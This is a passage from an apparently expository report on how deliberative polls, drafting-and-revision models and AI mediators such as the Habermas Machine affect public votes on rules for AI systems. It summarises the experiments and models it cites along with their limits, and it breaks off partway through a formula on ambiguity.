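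The effect of such notes on the discussion may be small. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute tasks before they discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Some watched an unrelated video. Others wrote down their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The rest explored the same questions with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral.

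Discussions after the chatbot task scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those after the video, and 0.27 higher than those after the writing task. Writing alone therefore made hardly any difference on average, though it improved the messages of participants who felt best prepared. The same language model acted as the chatbot and judged the discussions, which is a reason for some caution, although the researchers checked its scores against another model's and human judgements.

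Li and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot changed their opinions before the discussion, whereas the others changed theirs after it. In an AI consultation that used such a chatbot, participants' views might shift before they had heard from one another. The organiser would need to record their positions both before and after the chatbot task to know whether the chatbot or the other participants had changed their minds.

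Stating a position publicly, with reasons, has clearer benefits and drawbacks. In Geneva, it was associated with more relevant considerations and more resistance to the group's prior opinion, but also with smaller changes of mind, possibly because people don't like to back down in front of others. Reasons also seem to influence listeners. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three deliberative polls, the support people voiced for a proposal during discussion predicted how opinions changed, and the link was stronger when speakers justified their views well. The analysis is observational, so it can't establish that better reasons caused the change.

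For AI rules, a public round is most useful when participants already have views they can explain. Someone who thinks an AI should never give medical advice could say so and describe the experience behind it. If the subject is new to most of the group, the organiser could use the reflection-first format, asking for experiences and considerations before positions. This would let the nurse and the carer in the medicine example speak before anyone announced a preference. In Geneva, the format also produced learning without significant group influence, though it didn't produce the combination of better arguments and more opinion change that the researchers had hoped for.

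A published tally is the riskiest thing to show early, because people see what the majority wants but not why. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured how such a tally affects judgements that have no agreed right answer. They gave 2,159 people everyday moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum, such as whether it is wrong to hide being a millionaire from a partner. Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence. Some then saw how forum users had split on the dilemma, and all participants answered again.

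Participants read no arguments between their first and second judgements, but some saw a tally of others' verdicts. A judgement counted as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident. This happened to 15.9% of judgements among participants who saw the tally and 5.3% among those who saw no information about others. The tally also made some people more confident. Where confidence could still rise, it rose in 25.9% of cases with the tally and 8.6% without it.

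Some participants saw both the split and how certain each side was. Those in the minority weakened their positions less often when their own side was at least as certain as the majority. This could help people hold on to an unusual but well-founded concern, such as a disabled participant's objection to a popular rule. As Chen and colleagues note, it could equally help people hold on to a mistaken view.

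A tally can still help a moderator decide what to discuss. If 95% of a group privately support a rule against threats and 52% support a rule on political opinions, the group should probably spend its time on the second rule. The moderator can keep these figures from the group so that participants can discuss the reasons on each side before they learn which side is ahead.

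## Discussing before the final vote

If participants privately record their views before a discussion, the organiser can ask the same questions afterwards and see what changed. A deliberative poll follows this order (V-D-V) and treats the second set of answers as the result. Researchers have used the method since 1994 on subjects from crime to health care, and more recently on how chatbots and AI agents should behave.

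### What a deliberative poll measures

Unlike an ordinary poll, which records the opinions people already have, a deliberative poll is meant to record the opinions they would have if they knew more and had thought more (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*). The organisers survey a random sample and invite its members to a weekend of discussion. Those who accept receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. During the weekend, they discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. They then answer the survey again individually.

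Suppose 40% of participants support the rule "The AI should give its own opinion when asked" in the first survey and 55% support it in the second. The discussion may have caused the increase, but participants have also read the briefing materials, talked to their families and seen the news. The first survey may itself have started them thinking. To remove the changes that would have happened anyway, organisers can survey a control group twice without inviting it to the discussion:

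effect of taking part = participants' change − control group's change

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 poll about chatbots by Stanford University and Meta, the company that owns Facebook. Brazilian participants rated a proposal to let chatbots use people's emotional cues to direct a conversation, as long as users know about it. After discussion, their average rating rose from 6.69 to 7.16 out of 10, a statistically significant increase. But the control group's rating rose about as much without any discussion, from 6.57 to 7.06, so taking part made practically no difference.

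A control group that stays at home can show the effect of the whole event, but not whether it came from the reading or the discussion. To separate the two, some participants have to do the reading without the discussion.

### The New Haven experiment

Farrar and colleagues managed this by having participants discuss two issues in random order. They interviewed 1,032 people by telephone in and around New Haven, Connecticut. In March 2002, 133 of them came to a weekend of discussion, and the analysis covers 132.

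One issue was whether to expand the regional airport's passenger service, keep it as it was or end it. The other was whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. Each town could keep its own revenue, towns could share voluntarily, or the state could either offer incentives for sharing or require it.

The researchers randomly divided participants into 16 small groups. Eight groups discussed revenue sharing on Saturday morning and the airport in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. On Sunday, everyone returned to both issues. Participants answered the same survey before the weekend, after the first session and at the end.

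The second survey allows the best comparison. By then, all the participants had received the same briefing materials and spent a session in a discussion group, but only half had discussed revenue sharing.

The researchers converted each rating to a number from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement). For revenue sharing, they averaged the ratings of voluntary and state-encouraged sharing and subtracted the rating of local control. For the airport, they subtracted the rating of ending the service from the rating of expanding it. Both scores therefore range from −1 to 1.

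| Score | Before the weekend | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing over local control: discussed sharing first | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Sharing over local control: discussed the airport first | −0.074 | −0.086 | 0.232 |
| Expanding over ending airport service: discussed the airport first | 0.500 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Expanding over ending airport service: discussed sharing first | 0.577 | 0.493 | 0.526 |

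Support for sharing rose by 0.313 among people who had discussed it and fell by 0.012 among those who hadn't. (One sentence in the preprint swaps these figures, but its table and *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run policy experiments, both show the rise among those who had discussed sharing.) When the other half of the participants discussed sharing that afternoon, their support rose by 0.318.

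The discussion also changed which option won. Before the weekend, the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one-to-one, was state-encouraged sharing, but by the end it was voluntary sharing. The journal version, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), confirms that in each half of the participants, the winner changed during the period when that half discussed the issue. If the participants had chosen a policy by one-to-one votes, voting before the discussion would have produced a different policy from voting after it. But the two options are similar, since neither forces towns to share, and the change may have depended on a few people. On the airport issue, expansion won in all three surveys.

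### Whether the order of the issues had a lasting effect

An organiser with several AI rules to discuss has to choose which comes first. In New Haven, the order of discussion made little difference to the final result on revenue sharing, where the two halves ended at 0.250 and 0.232.

On airport expansion, the halves ended further apart. Support finished at 0.336 among people who discussed it first and 0.526 among those who discussed it second, though part of this gap existed from the start. Support fell by 0.164 in the first group and 0.051 in the second, a difference of 0.113. Combining the published standard errors, which measure how much each estimate would typically vary by chance, gives a standard error of about 0.11 for this difference, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

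The experiment can't rule out that the order of issues matters, though. The 95% confidence interval for the airport runs from about −0.10 to 0.32, so it includes an effect as large as that of the first session on revenue sharing. The true uncertainty may be larger, because members of a small group influence one another and there were only 16 groups.

The Sunday session could also have reduced any effect of order by letting people reconsider the first issue after discussing the second. This would be useful for related AI rules. For example, a group that has approved a rule on remembering past conversations might want to revisit it after discussing privacy. Taking a final vote on each rule as soon as its session ends would prevent this.

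### Reading, listening and talking

On revenue sharing, the briefing materials alone had little effect. People who hadn't yet discussed the issue had received the same materials as everyone else, and their average position hardly moved.

People who hadn't yet discussed revenue sharing hadn't learned much about it either. The surveys included two factual questions on the subject, one of which was whether state law allowed towns to share property tax. Among those who discussed the issue first, the average share of correct answers rose from 23.5% to 64.0% by the second survey. Among the others, it rose from 27.3% to 33.6%, then to 52.3% once they had discussed it too. Two questions are only a rough measure of knowledge, but the difference is large.

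Each session combined small-group discussion with questions to experts, and Farrar and colleagues could not separate their effects, so the results don't show that people learned from one another. An organiser who copied only the small groups might get a smaller or different effect. In the Geneva experiment, where students received no briefing and met no experts, the groups whose views changed most showed no measurable learning.

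Support for expanding the airport, by contrast, fell in both halves before the second survey, by 0.168 among those who had discussed the airport and 0.085 among those who hadn't. The difference between these declines was not significant. Farrar and colleagues suspect that much of the change came from reading and conversations at home. But New Haven had no control group outside the event, so news coverage could also have changed people's views. The first survey was by telephone and the later ones were on paper, which may also have affected some answers.

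An Australian case also suggests that much of the change in people's views can happen before formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied a citizens' jury, a small panel of the public, that considered the future of a road through rainforest in Queensland. The jurors' views changed more while they were gathering information than during the formal discussion that followed. The study covered only one small jury with a fixed order of stages, so Goodin and Niemeyer couldn't test whether the discussion would have had more effect if it had come first.

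Farrar and colleagues attribute the difference between their two issues to how familiar each one was. The main local newspaper had published 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing seven times, so many people had probably already heard the main arguments about the airport. Other deliberative polls fit this explanation. Across seven of them, the journal version reports a correlation of −0.61 between how much participants knew beforehand and how far average opinion moved.

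If the same holds for AI, discussion should change votes most on unfamiliar questions, such as when an AI agent should ask for approval before spending money. It should matter less for a rule against threats, which people can judge from everyday experience. An organiser with time to discuss only some rules could start with the unfamiliar ones.

New information may not be the main thing people learn from each other. *Beyond Polarization* studied a deliberative poll at American colleges and found a link between the support voiced in discussion and changes in participants' opinions. Good justifications strengthened this link, but there was no sign that new arguments did. The link also held among people who said nothing on the topic. A one-point rise in the average support expressed, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with a shift of 1.19 points out of 10 in these listeners' opinions, though the briefing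 may have persuaded both speakers and listeners.

### Rankings that fit on a line

Discussion can also bring people's rankings closer to single-peakedness, which rules out majority cycles. Suppose an AI could refuse medical questions, answer them with a warning or answer them freely. Five people rank the options as follows:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
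| 1 | Refuse | Warn | Answer freely |
| 2 | Answer freely | Warn | Refuse |
| 3 | Warn | Refuse | Answer freely |
| 4 | Warn | Answer freely | Refuse |
| 5 | Refuse | Answer freely | Warn |

The first four rankings fit a line that runs from refusing to warning to answering freely, because each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The fifth person prefers both ends to the middle, perhaps because they think warnings give a false sense of safety. No line fits all five rankings, because each option is someone's last choice and so can't be in the middle.

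In a large group, one line almost never fits everyone, so Farrar and colleagues measure how close the group comes:

S = m / n

Here n is the number of people, and m is the size of the largest set of people whose rankings all fit one line. In the example, S is 4/5, or 0.8.

In New Haven, S for revenue sharing rose from 0.52 before the weekend to 0.80 at the end. The increase again followed the discussion:

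| S for revenue sharing | Before the weekend | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed sharing first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Discussed the airport first | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Everyone | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

For the airport, S rose only from 0.77 to 0.81. Farrar and colleagues interpret the airport's higher starting value as a sign that people's views on it were already better organised, though they acknowledge that S tends to be higher when there are fewer options. With three options and no ties, at least two-thirds of people always fit some line, whereas with four options the minimum is one-third. As a share of the possible range above the minimum, S rose from about 28% to 70% for revenue sharing and from about 31% to 43% for the airport. On this measure, opinions on the two issues were about equally organised at the start, but discussion had much more effect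 on revenue sharing.

A higher S does not mean that people agree. Someone who wants an AI to refuse every medical question and someone who wants it to answer them all can have preferences that fit the same line. In New Haven, revenue sharing already had a Condorcet winner when S was 0.52, so the winner changed because people's preferences changed, not because discussion resolved a majority cycle.

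An organiser shouldn't necessarily want everyone to see the options along one line. Farrar and colleagues suggest that participants may reach a shared understanding of the issue, but may also simply adopt the arrangement that political elites use. If briefing materials on AI presented every rule as a choice between caution and freedom, a participant who mainly cares about who profits from users' data might learn to rank the rules along that line, and the organiser would no longer see the original concern.

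### Whether discussion distorts opinion

Critics of group deliberation worry that people will conform, become more extreme or defer to more privileged members. Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for these patterns in *Deliberative Distortions?*, using data from 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, so the data include 2,601 group-issue pairs.

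The researchers measured homogenisation, or how much closer together a group's opinions became, by the fall in their standard deviation. They counted a group as polarised if its average moved towards the nearer end of the scale, and as dominated if its average moved towards the initial position of its advantaged members. They tested separately for domination by men, better-educated people, people with higher incomes, and people with all three advantages.

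| Pattern | Share of combinations | Average change on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

Groups became slightly more alike on average, but they moved away from the nearer extreme more often than towards it, and slightly more often away from their advantaged members' position than towards it. The average participant moved by 0.203 on the same scale, so these results were not due to people refusing to change their minds.

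Even the small amount of homogenisation may not come from discussion. *Beyond Polarization* compared participants with control groups in two polls that Meta held with Stanford, on virtual worlds in 2022 and chatbots in 2023. The control groups' opinions also became less spread out the second time they answered, on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and nearly all 44 in 2023. The change was less consistent among participants, whose opinions in 2022 became less spread out on 43 questions and more spread out on 28.

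Luskin and colleagues take the weak patterns as a sign that participants were mostly weighing arguments rather than yielding to social pressure. That inference is less certain than the measurements, because a confident speaker could pull one group up the scale and another group down, leaving the average change close to zero. But such a speaker would also tend to bring each group's members closer together, and they moved only slightly closer.

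The result may not carry over to groups that have to agree on a text. Deliberative polls do not ask for consensus, and they avoid public votes and shows of hands. Luskin and colleagues think these features, along with the random mixing of participants, help prevent conformity, but they did not test the features separately. An organiser who asks each table to agree on one list of AI rules would give people a reason to conform.

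### The 2023 poll on chatbots

The 2023 poll on chatbots has the most detailed published results of any deliberative poll on AI. It took place online on a weekend in October, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and a control group of 1,108. Participants discussed 38 proposals. Software managed the queue of speakers in each small group and moved the group through the agenda.

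The table shows how much more the average rating, from 0 to 10, changed among participants than in the control group. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
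| Be as humanlike as possible even if the user is not informed | −0.52* | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| Help users with their relationships without the other person knowing | −0.73* | +0.45* | +0.27 | −0.27 |

Opinions changed most consistently on control over personal data. Support for using past conversations without telling the user fell in every country, for example from 43.7% to 34.0% in the United States. Opposition became the majority view in Brazil, Germany and the United States, rising from 35.7% to 51.8% among Americans. Support for using past conversations when users know and can delete them rose in every country, for example from 74.6% to 87.8% in Spain, though most people in each country already supported this before the weekend.

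Discussion may have changed which answer was most popular among American participants when asked how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. Before the weekend, "every time it responds" led with 33.6%. Afterwards, it had 19%, while 39% chose telling users when they first register and 37% chose periodic reminders. The control group showed no such shift towards less frequent reminders, so taking part probably had an effect, but the two-point lead is too small to show which of the two alternatives Americans preferred.

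Other changes were no larger among participants than in the control group. American support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible, if users know, rose from 47.1% to 51.7%, a majority. But the average rating rose by 0.10 among participants and by 0.40 in the control group. Without a control group, an organiser could easily have credited the new majority to the discussion.

Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons with the control group were statistically significant. About seven would be significant by chance if the event had no effect. So the event did change opinions, but an isolated result in one country could be due to chance, particularly where opinion in the other countries moved the opposite way, as it did on help with relationships.

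The control group may also not be comparable to the participants. The polling company divided people who had expressed interest into an invited group and a control group, but only 38.9% of those invited took part, compared with 73.8% of the controls. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those willing to fill in a second survey. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the discussions. Comparing changes in ratings instead of final ratings removes these initial differences, but the participants' ratings might have changed differently from the controls' even without the event.

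In *Beyond Polarization*, discussion also reduced the share of "no opinion" answers among participants from 9.2% to 5.9%, while the control group's share stayed at about 8%. This could affect which rules win even if nobody switches sides. In the 2023 collective constitution, a "Pass / Unsure" vote lowered a statement's score as much as a disagreement did. If 70% of each of two groups agree with an unfamiliar rule and 20% pass, the rule scores 0.49. If discussion persuades half of those who passed to agree, it scores 0.64.

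Discussion also changed how people ranked relative to one another, but not by much. *Beyond Polarization* measures this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of people keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs reverse their order as keep it. On the typical question in 2023, τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, which means that roughly 34% of pairs changed places among participants and 31% in the control group. The control group only answered the survey twice, so much of the movement in any before-and-after survey is ordinary inconsistency.

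### Later polls on AI agents

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford held a poll on AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025) reports a control group of 1,033. People broadly supported personalised agents, but Stanford University's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that they were less comfortable with agents completing tasks by themselves if this was not transparent.

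A November 2025 poll involved 503 people in the United States and India, and several companies took part, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. The main finding in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* is that participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them rather than guessing from their location or language.

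These summaries describe participants' final views but give no figures for how much opinion on each proposal changed. That is enough for a company that wants to know what informed users think, but it doesn't show that discussion produced the preference for safeguards. People may have held that preference from the start, and it was already strong in the first survey of the 2023 poll.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has also applied the method to a law, Colorado's act on AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as work and housing. It compared 202 participants from across the country with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67. With so few participants, the Colorado poll could detect only fairly large changes.

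### How soon to vote after the discussion

The effects of discussion can fade. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed the participants of "America in One Room". In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend discussing issues such as immigration and health care, and 844 others formed a control group. Republicans and Democrats started at opposite extremes on 26 proposals. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' averages had moved closer together on 20 of them, while the control group had hardly changed.

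Ten months later, in the middle of a presidential campaign, participants' views had moved considerably back toward where they started. Compared with the control group, the discussion had little or no lasting effect on their policy views. An organiser who held the discussion in September and the vote the following July might therefore get much the same result as without any discussion.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine a public consultation, because the aim is to learn what people think when the arguments are fresh. That is a good reason to vote soon after the discussion. But an AI model's constitution can stay in use after participants no longer hold the views behind it. If people return to their earlier opinion within a year, the developer has to decide whether the rule should follow the considered view or the one users hold while using the model. Asking participants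 again after several months would at least show how many rules this affects.

### Proposals fixed beforehand

In every poll reported in detail here, the organisers wrote the options before the participants arrived. The New Haven participants chose among three futures for the airport and four ways to handle tax revenue. In the 2023 poll on chatbots, participants could write questions for the experts, but they could not add proposals or reword the existing ones.

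These polls therefore test how discussion affects a vote on a given list (D-V). They can't show what would have happened if the participants had proposed rules before or after the discussion. Someone in the chatbot poll might have wanted a company to delete past conversations after a month unless the user asked it to keep them. The ballot offered deletion only as something users could do themselves, so participants could not have voted for this rule even if they all wanted it.

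The wording of the list also determined much of what participants could show they valued in discussion. Several chatbot proposals came in pairs that differed only in whether the user was informed. This made it easy for participants to show that they cared about disclosure, and Chang and colleagues name transparency among their main conclusions. If the list had paired free chatbots with paid ones, participants might have shown an equally strong concern about cost.

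An organiser could test this by giving every group the same briefing and discussion, then letting a randomly chosen half of them add proposals before the final vote. If the added proposals often won, the fixed list had left out something people wanted after discussing the subject.

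## Drafting and revising: how long the first text matters

In a deliberative poll, the list of proposals stays the same from the first survey to the last, but a constitution usually changes as people draft, criticise and revise it. Each draft reflects the proposals and discussion that came before it, and the next readers start from it. Someone who would have written a very different rule from scratch may change only a few words of the draft. The draft then acts as an anchor, much as the first wording on an approval ballot can.

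### Revising a text two people at a time

*Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026) introduces a mathematical model of drafting with the example of a rule for a research lab. A professor writes the first draft, and pairs of students then revise it, one pair after another. Some students want more supervision and others want more independence, but a large edit takes effort and may seem confrontational.

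The model places every possible text on a line from 0 to 1. For a rule on political opinions, 0 could mean that the AI never gives its own opinion and 1 that it always does. In each round, two randomly chosen participants, whose ideal texts are at U and V, revise the current text:

new position = (1 − λ) × median(U, V, current) + λ × current

The median is the result of bargaining between two participants. If both want to move the text in the same direction, they agree on the smaller of the two moves. If they want to move it in opposite directions, they can't agree and the text stays as it is. The number λ (at least 0 and below 1) measures anchoring, which is how far participants shift towards the current text before they bargain.

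For example, suppose the current text is at 0.2 and the participants' ideals are at 0.6 and 0.8. Without anchoring (λ = 0), the text moves to the median of the three numbers, 0.6. With λ = 0.5, it moves only to 0.4, even though both participants wanted at least 0.6.

We can see how long the first draft matters by running the process twice with the same pairs in the same order but different first drafts. One text is at 0.2 and the other at 0.7 when the participants from the example arrive. Without anchoring, the text at 0.2 moves to 0.6 and the other stays at 0.7, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the text at 0.2 moves only to 0.4, so the gap is still 0.3.

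Tu and Goel prove that, on average, each round leaves at most (1 + λ)/2 of the gap. At least λ of it always remains, because each text keeps that share of its old position. These two limits determine how many rounds it takes for the expected gap to fall to 5% of its original size:

| Anchoring (λ) | Largest expected share of the gap left after one round | Rounds that guarantee a fall to 5% | Fewest rounds in which it could happen |
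|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 11 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 59 | 29 |

The first draft's influence fades fastest when everyone has the same ideal text. It fades slowest when the public is split evenly between the two ends of the line, because half of all pairs then disagree about which way to move the text and leave it unchanged. The first draft therefore lasts longest on the most divisive rules, where an organiser has most reason to worry about who wrote it.

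Few public processes have close to 59 rounds of revision. With λ = 0.9 and two rounds, at least 81% of the gap between two possible first drafts would remain.

### Slower but more stable

Strong anchoring also has the advantage that each pair moves the text only slightly, so the text reflects the edits of many pairs. Without anchoring, two people with unusual views can move it a long way in a single round, even after the first draft has stopped mattering.

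Tu and Goel measure the quality of a text by its average distance from participants' ideals. They prove that in the long run, stronger anchoring never increases the expected distance, whatever the public's views. If ideals are spread evenly along the line, the expected distance without anchoring is about 14% above the lowest possible. It is between 4% and 6% above with λ = 0.5, and less than 1% above with λ = 0.9.

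The improvement doesn't occur in every case. If about 71% of people are at one end of the line and 29% at the other, the expected distance is about 21% above the lowest possible, whatever the value of λ. Strong anchoring also keeps the text close to a point where the pushes in each direction balance, which may differ from the median ideal when opinion is lopsided.

These benefits come only after enough rounds. An organiser who stops after two gets a text that resembles the first draft, and its stability is weak evidence that the public likes it.

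The figures also depend on the strong assumptions that everyone has the same λ and that every text fits on one line. A real rule on political opinions could vary in several ways at once, such as which topics it covers, whether the user has to ask, and how the AI presents other views. Tu and Goel tested the model with simulations but not with people, so nobody knows what value of λ would describe members of the public editing AI rules. λ could well be higher for a polished draft with a company's name on it than for rough notes.

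### When the first speaker sets the starting point

The first position someone states in a discussion can have the same effect as a written draft. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) models a group that has to agree on a number. Members speak in a fixed order, round after round. In the simplest version, everyone trusts everyone else equally, so after each speech every listener moves halfway towards the speaker's current position.

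The group always reaches a consensus in this version, but earlier speakers have more influence on it. In a group of three, the first speaker's original position gets a weight of 4/7, the second speaker's 2/7 and the third speaker's 1/7. If the three start at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 and speak in that order, they agree on 0.4. If they speak in the reverse order, they agree on about 0.66. The average of their original positions is 0.53.

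The first speaker has extra influence in the model even though nobody is stubborn or afraid to disagree. The second speaker moves halfway towards the first before saying anything, so the group never hears the second speaker's original view. As the group grows, the first speaker's weight falls towards one half but never below it. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also simulated groups whose members differed in reliability, and the first speaker had extra influence even when everyone else was more reliable.

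Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, extended the idea from numbers to rankings of three options, which are more like a vote on competing rules. They simulated groups of 3 to 99 people and checked whose original ranking was closest to the group's final one, allowing ties.

| Person | Closest in groups of 3 | Closest in large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks first, without the most social influence | 54% | 35% to 37% |
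| Neither speaks first nor has the most social influence | 25% | about 8% |

The person with the most social influence was closest to the group's result in 64% of groups of three but only 32% of groups of seven, and had no noticeable advantage in large groups. So in these simulations, a moderator's choice of first speaker would affect a large group's result more than the presence of a respected member would.

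Rafiee Rad and colleagues also found that when anchoring was stronger, rankings often came closer to fitting on one line. So when rankings fit one line better after a discussion, as they did in New Haven, the reason may be that people followed whoever spoke first.

If the same group meets several times, the advantage may shift from early to late speakers. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq, 2018) reports simulations in which three people repeatedly estimated quantities together. Early speakers had more influence on the discussion at hand. But late speakers had already learned from the others, so their first stated estimates looked unusually accurate, and the group trusted them more in later discussions. This effect requires a right answer against which members can judge one another, and discussions of values usually lack one.

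All these results come from models. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad searched the literature extensively and found no established empirical evidence for the particular effect they describe, only anecdotes and hints from research on company boards. Still, the models are another reason for organisers to collect private notes before anyone speaks.

### The Habermas Machine

An AI system can write the draft after hearing from everyone separately, which removes the first speaker altogether. Researchers at Google DeepMind built such a system and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes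 and went through six steps:

1. Each participant privately wrote an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. The system wrote several drafts of a statement for the group.
3. Participants rated and ranked the drafts, and a ranked-choice count selected a winner.
4. Each participant privately wrote a critique of the winner.
5. The system used the opinions, the critiques and the winning draft to write revised statements, which participants also ranked.
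6. Participants chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The order is roughly P-W-V-P-W-V, since the critiques are a second round of written proposals. Participants never talked to one another.

The drafting step includes a simulated vote. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system writes 16 candidate texts, predicts how each participant would rank them and keeps only the predicted winner. It does this four times, and participants rank the four winners. The system therefore discards 60 of 64 texts before participants read any of them. If one of the 60 contained a minority's preferred wording, its members would not know it had existed.

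To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues accounted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's. The mediators weren't professionals, so the experiment can't show how the system would compare with an experienced facilitator.

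### What the critiques changed

People preferred the revised statement to the first winner 64% to 68% of the time across three sets of groups with 1,692 participants. They might have liked it better just because it came later and they had worked for it. To check, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, one that had seen the critiques and one that hadn't. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, so asking for criticism and acting on it did improve the text in their eyes.

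The critiques also gave minorities more influence on the wording. The researchers used a language model to place each opinion and each group statement on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. They then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the group statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. An organiser who stopped after the first draft would have published a text closer to the majority's position than the revised one.

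Participants' own opinions moved the other way. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A group could therefore end up with a text that gave the minority view more space, even though fewer people now held that view.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to four people in every hundred moving from the smaller side to the larger. In one set of groups, the share with all members on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. After 60% of rounds, however, participants reported that their view had not changed.

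Agreement didn't change in 75 further groups, where 372 participants read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. This suggests that the drafted statement, or the process of working on it, increased agreement in the other groups.

*Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that simply showing people an AI's consensus statement may amount to "leading the witness". Tessler and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority were not significantly more likely to move that way. The same was true of statements leaning towards "agree". Biased drafts therefore don't seem to explain the changes in opinion.

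But this doesn't show how long the first draft mattered. The system always had the first winning statement as input when it wrote the revision, and the researchers didn't give similar groups different first drafts. Even a revised statement that 68% of people prefer could still depend heavily on the first draft. In Tu and Goel's model, a single revision always leaves at least a fraction λ of the gap between two starting texts.

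### Replication and criticism

In the published replication, the same team recruited 200 people who matched the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status, and held three weekly online sessions. Participants liked the statements about as much as the earlier groups had, and agreement rose again. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. For example, support for making asylum policy easier rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not move.

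These sessions had no expert testimony or fact-finding, and the system doesn't check facts. If several participants share a mistaken belief about how chatbots store conversations, the draft may repeat it, and everyone may then read it as the group's view.

The team's 2024 paper presented the extra weight for minorities as evidence that the system avoids a tyranny of the majority. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe it less favourably in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. They write that the first statements represented both sides fairly, while the revised ones tended to over-weight minorities. They point out that a designer can adjust the balance by changing how the system counts the predicted rankings. The choice of counting rule is therefore partly political, and an organiser should make it openly.

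Chooi and colleagues object that the present counting rule lets the majority decide, and that the minority has influence only on average. Suppose the system writes 99 neutral statements that everyone finds interchangeable and one that insults a minority. The insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. They propose a guarantee that depends on a group's size. A group with 30% of the participants could block a statement if all its members preferred the same set of alternatives to it, and that set made up more than 70% of what the system might write. A minority of 2% could block the insult, because all its members prefer the other 99% of statements. Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated, so it still needs a trial with real groups.

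Another suspicion is that an AI wins agreement by writing vaguely. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this on the Habermas Machine's own statements. They had a language model play 30 people with different views and judge whether each text permitted various concrete cases. If p is the average judgement that a text permits a case, on a scale from 0 to 1, its ambiguity for that case is:

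4 × p × (1 − p)

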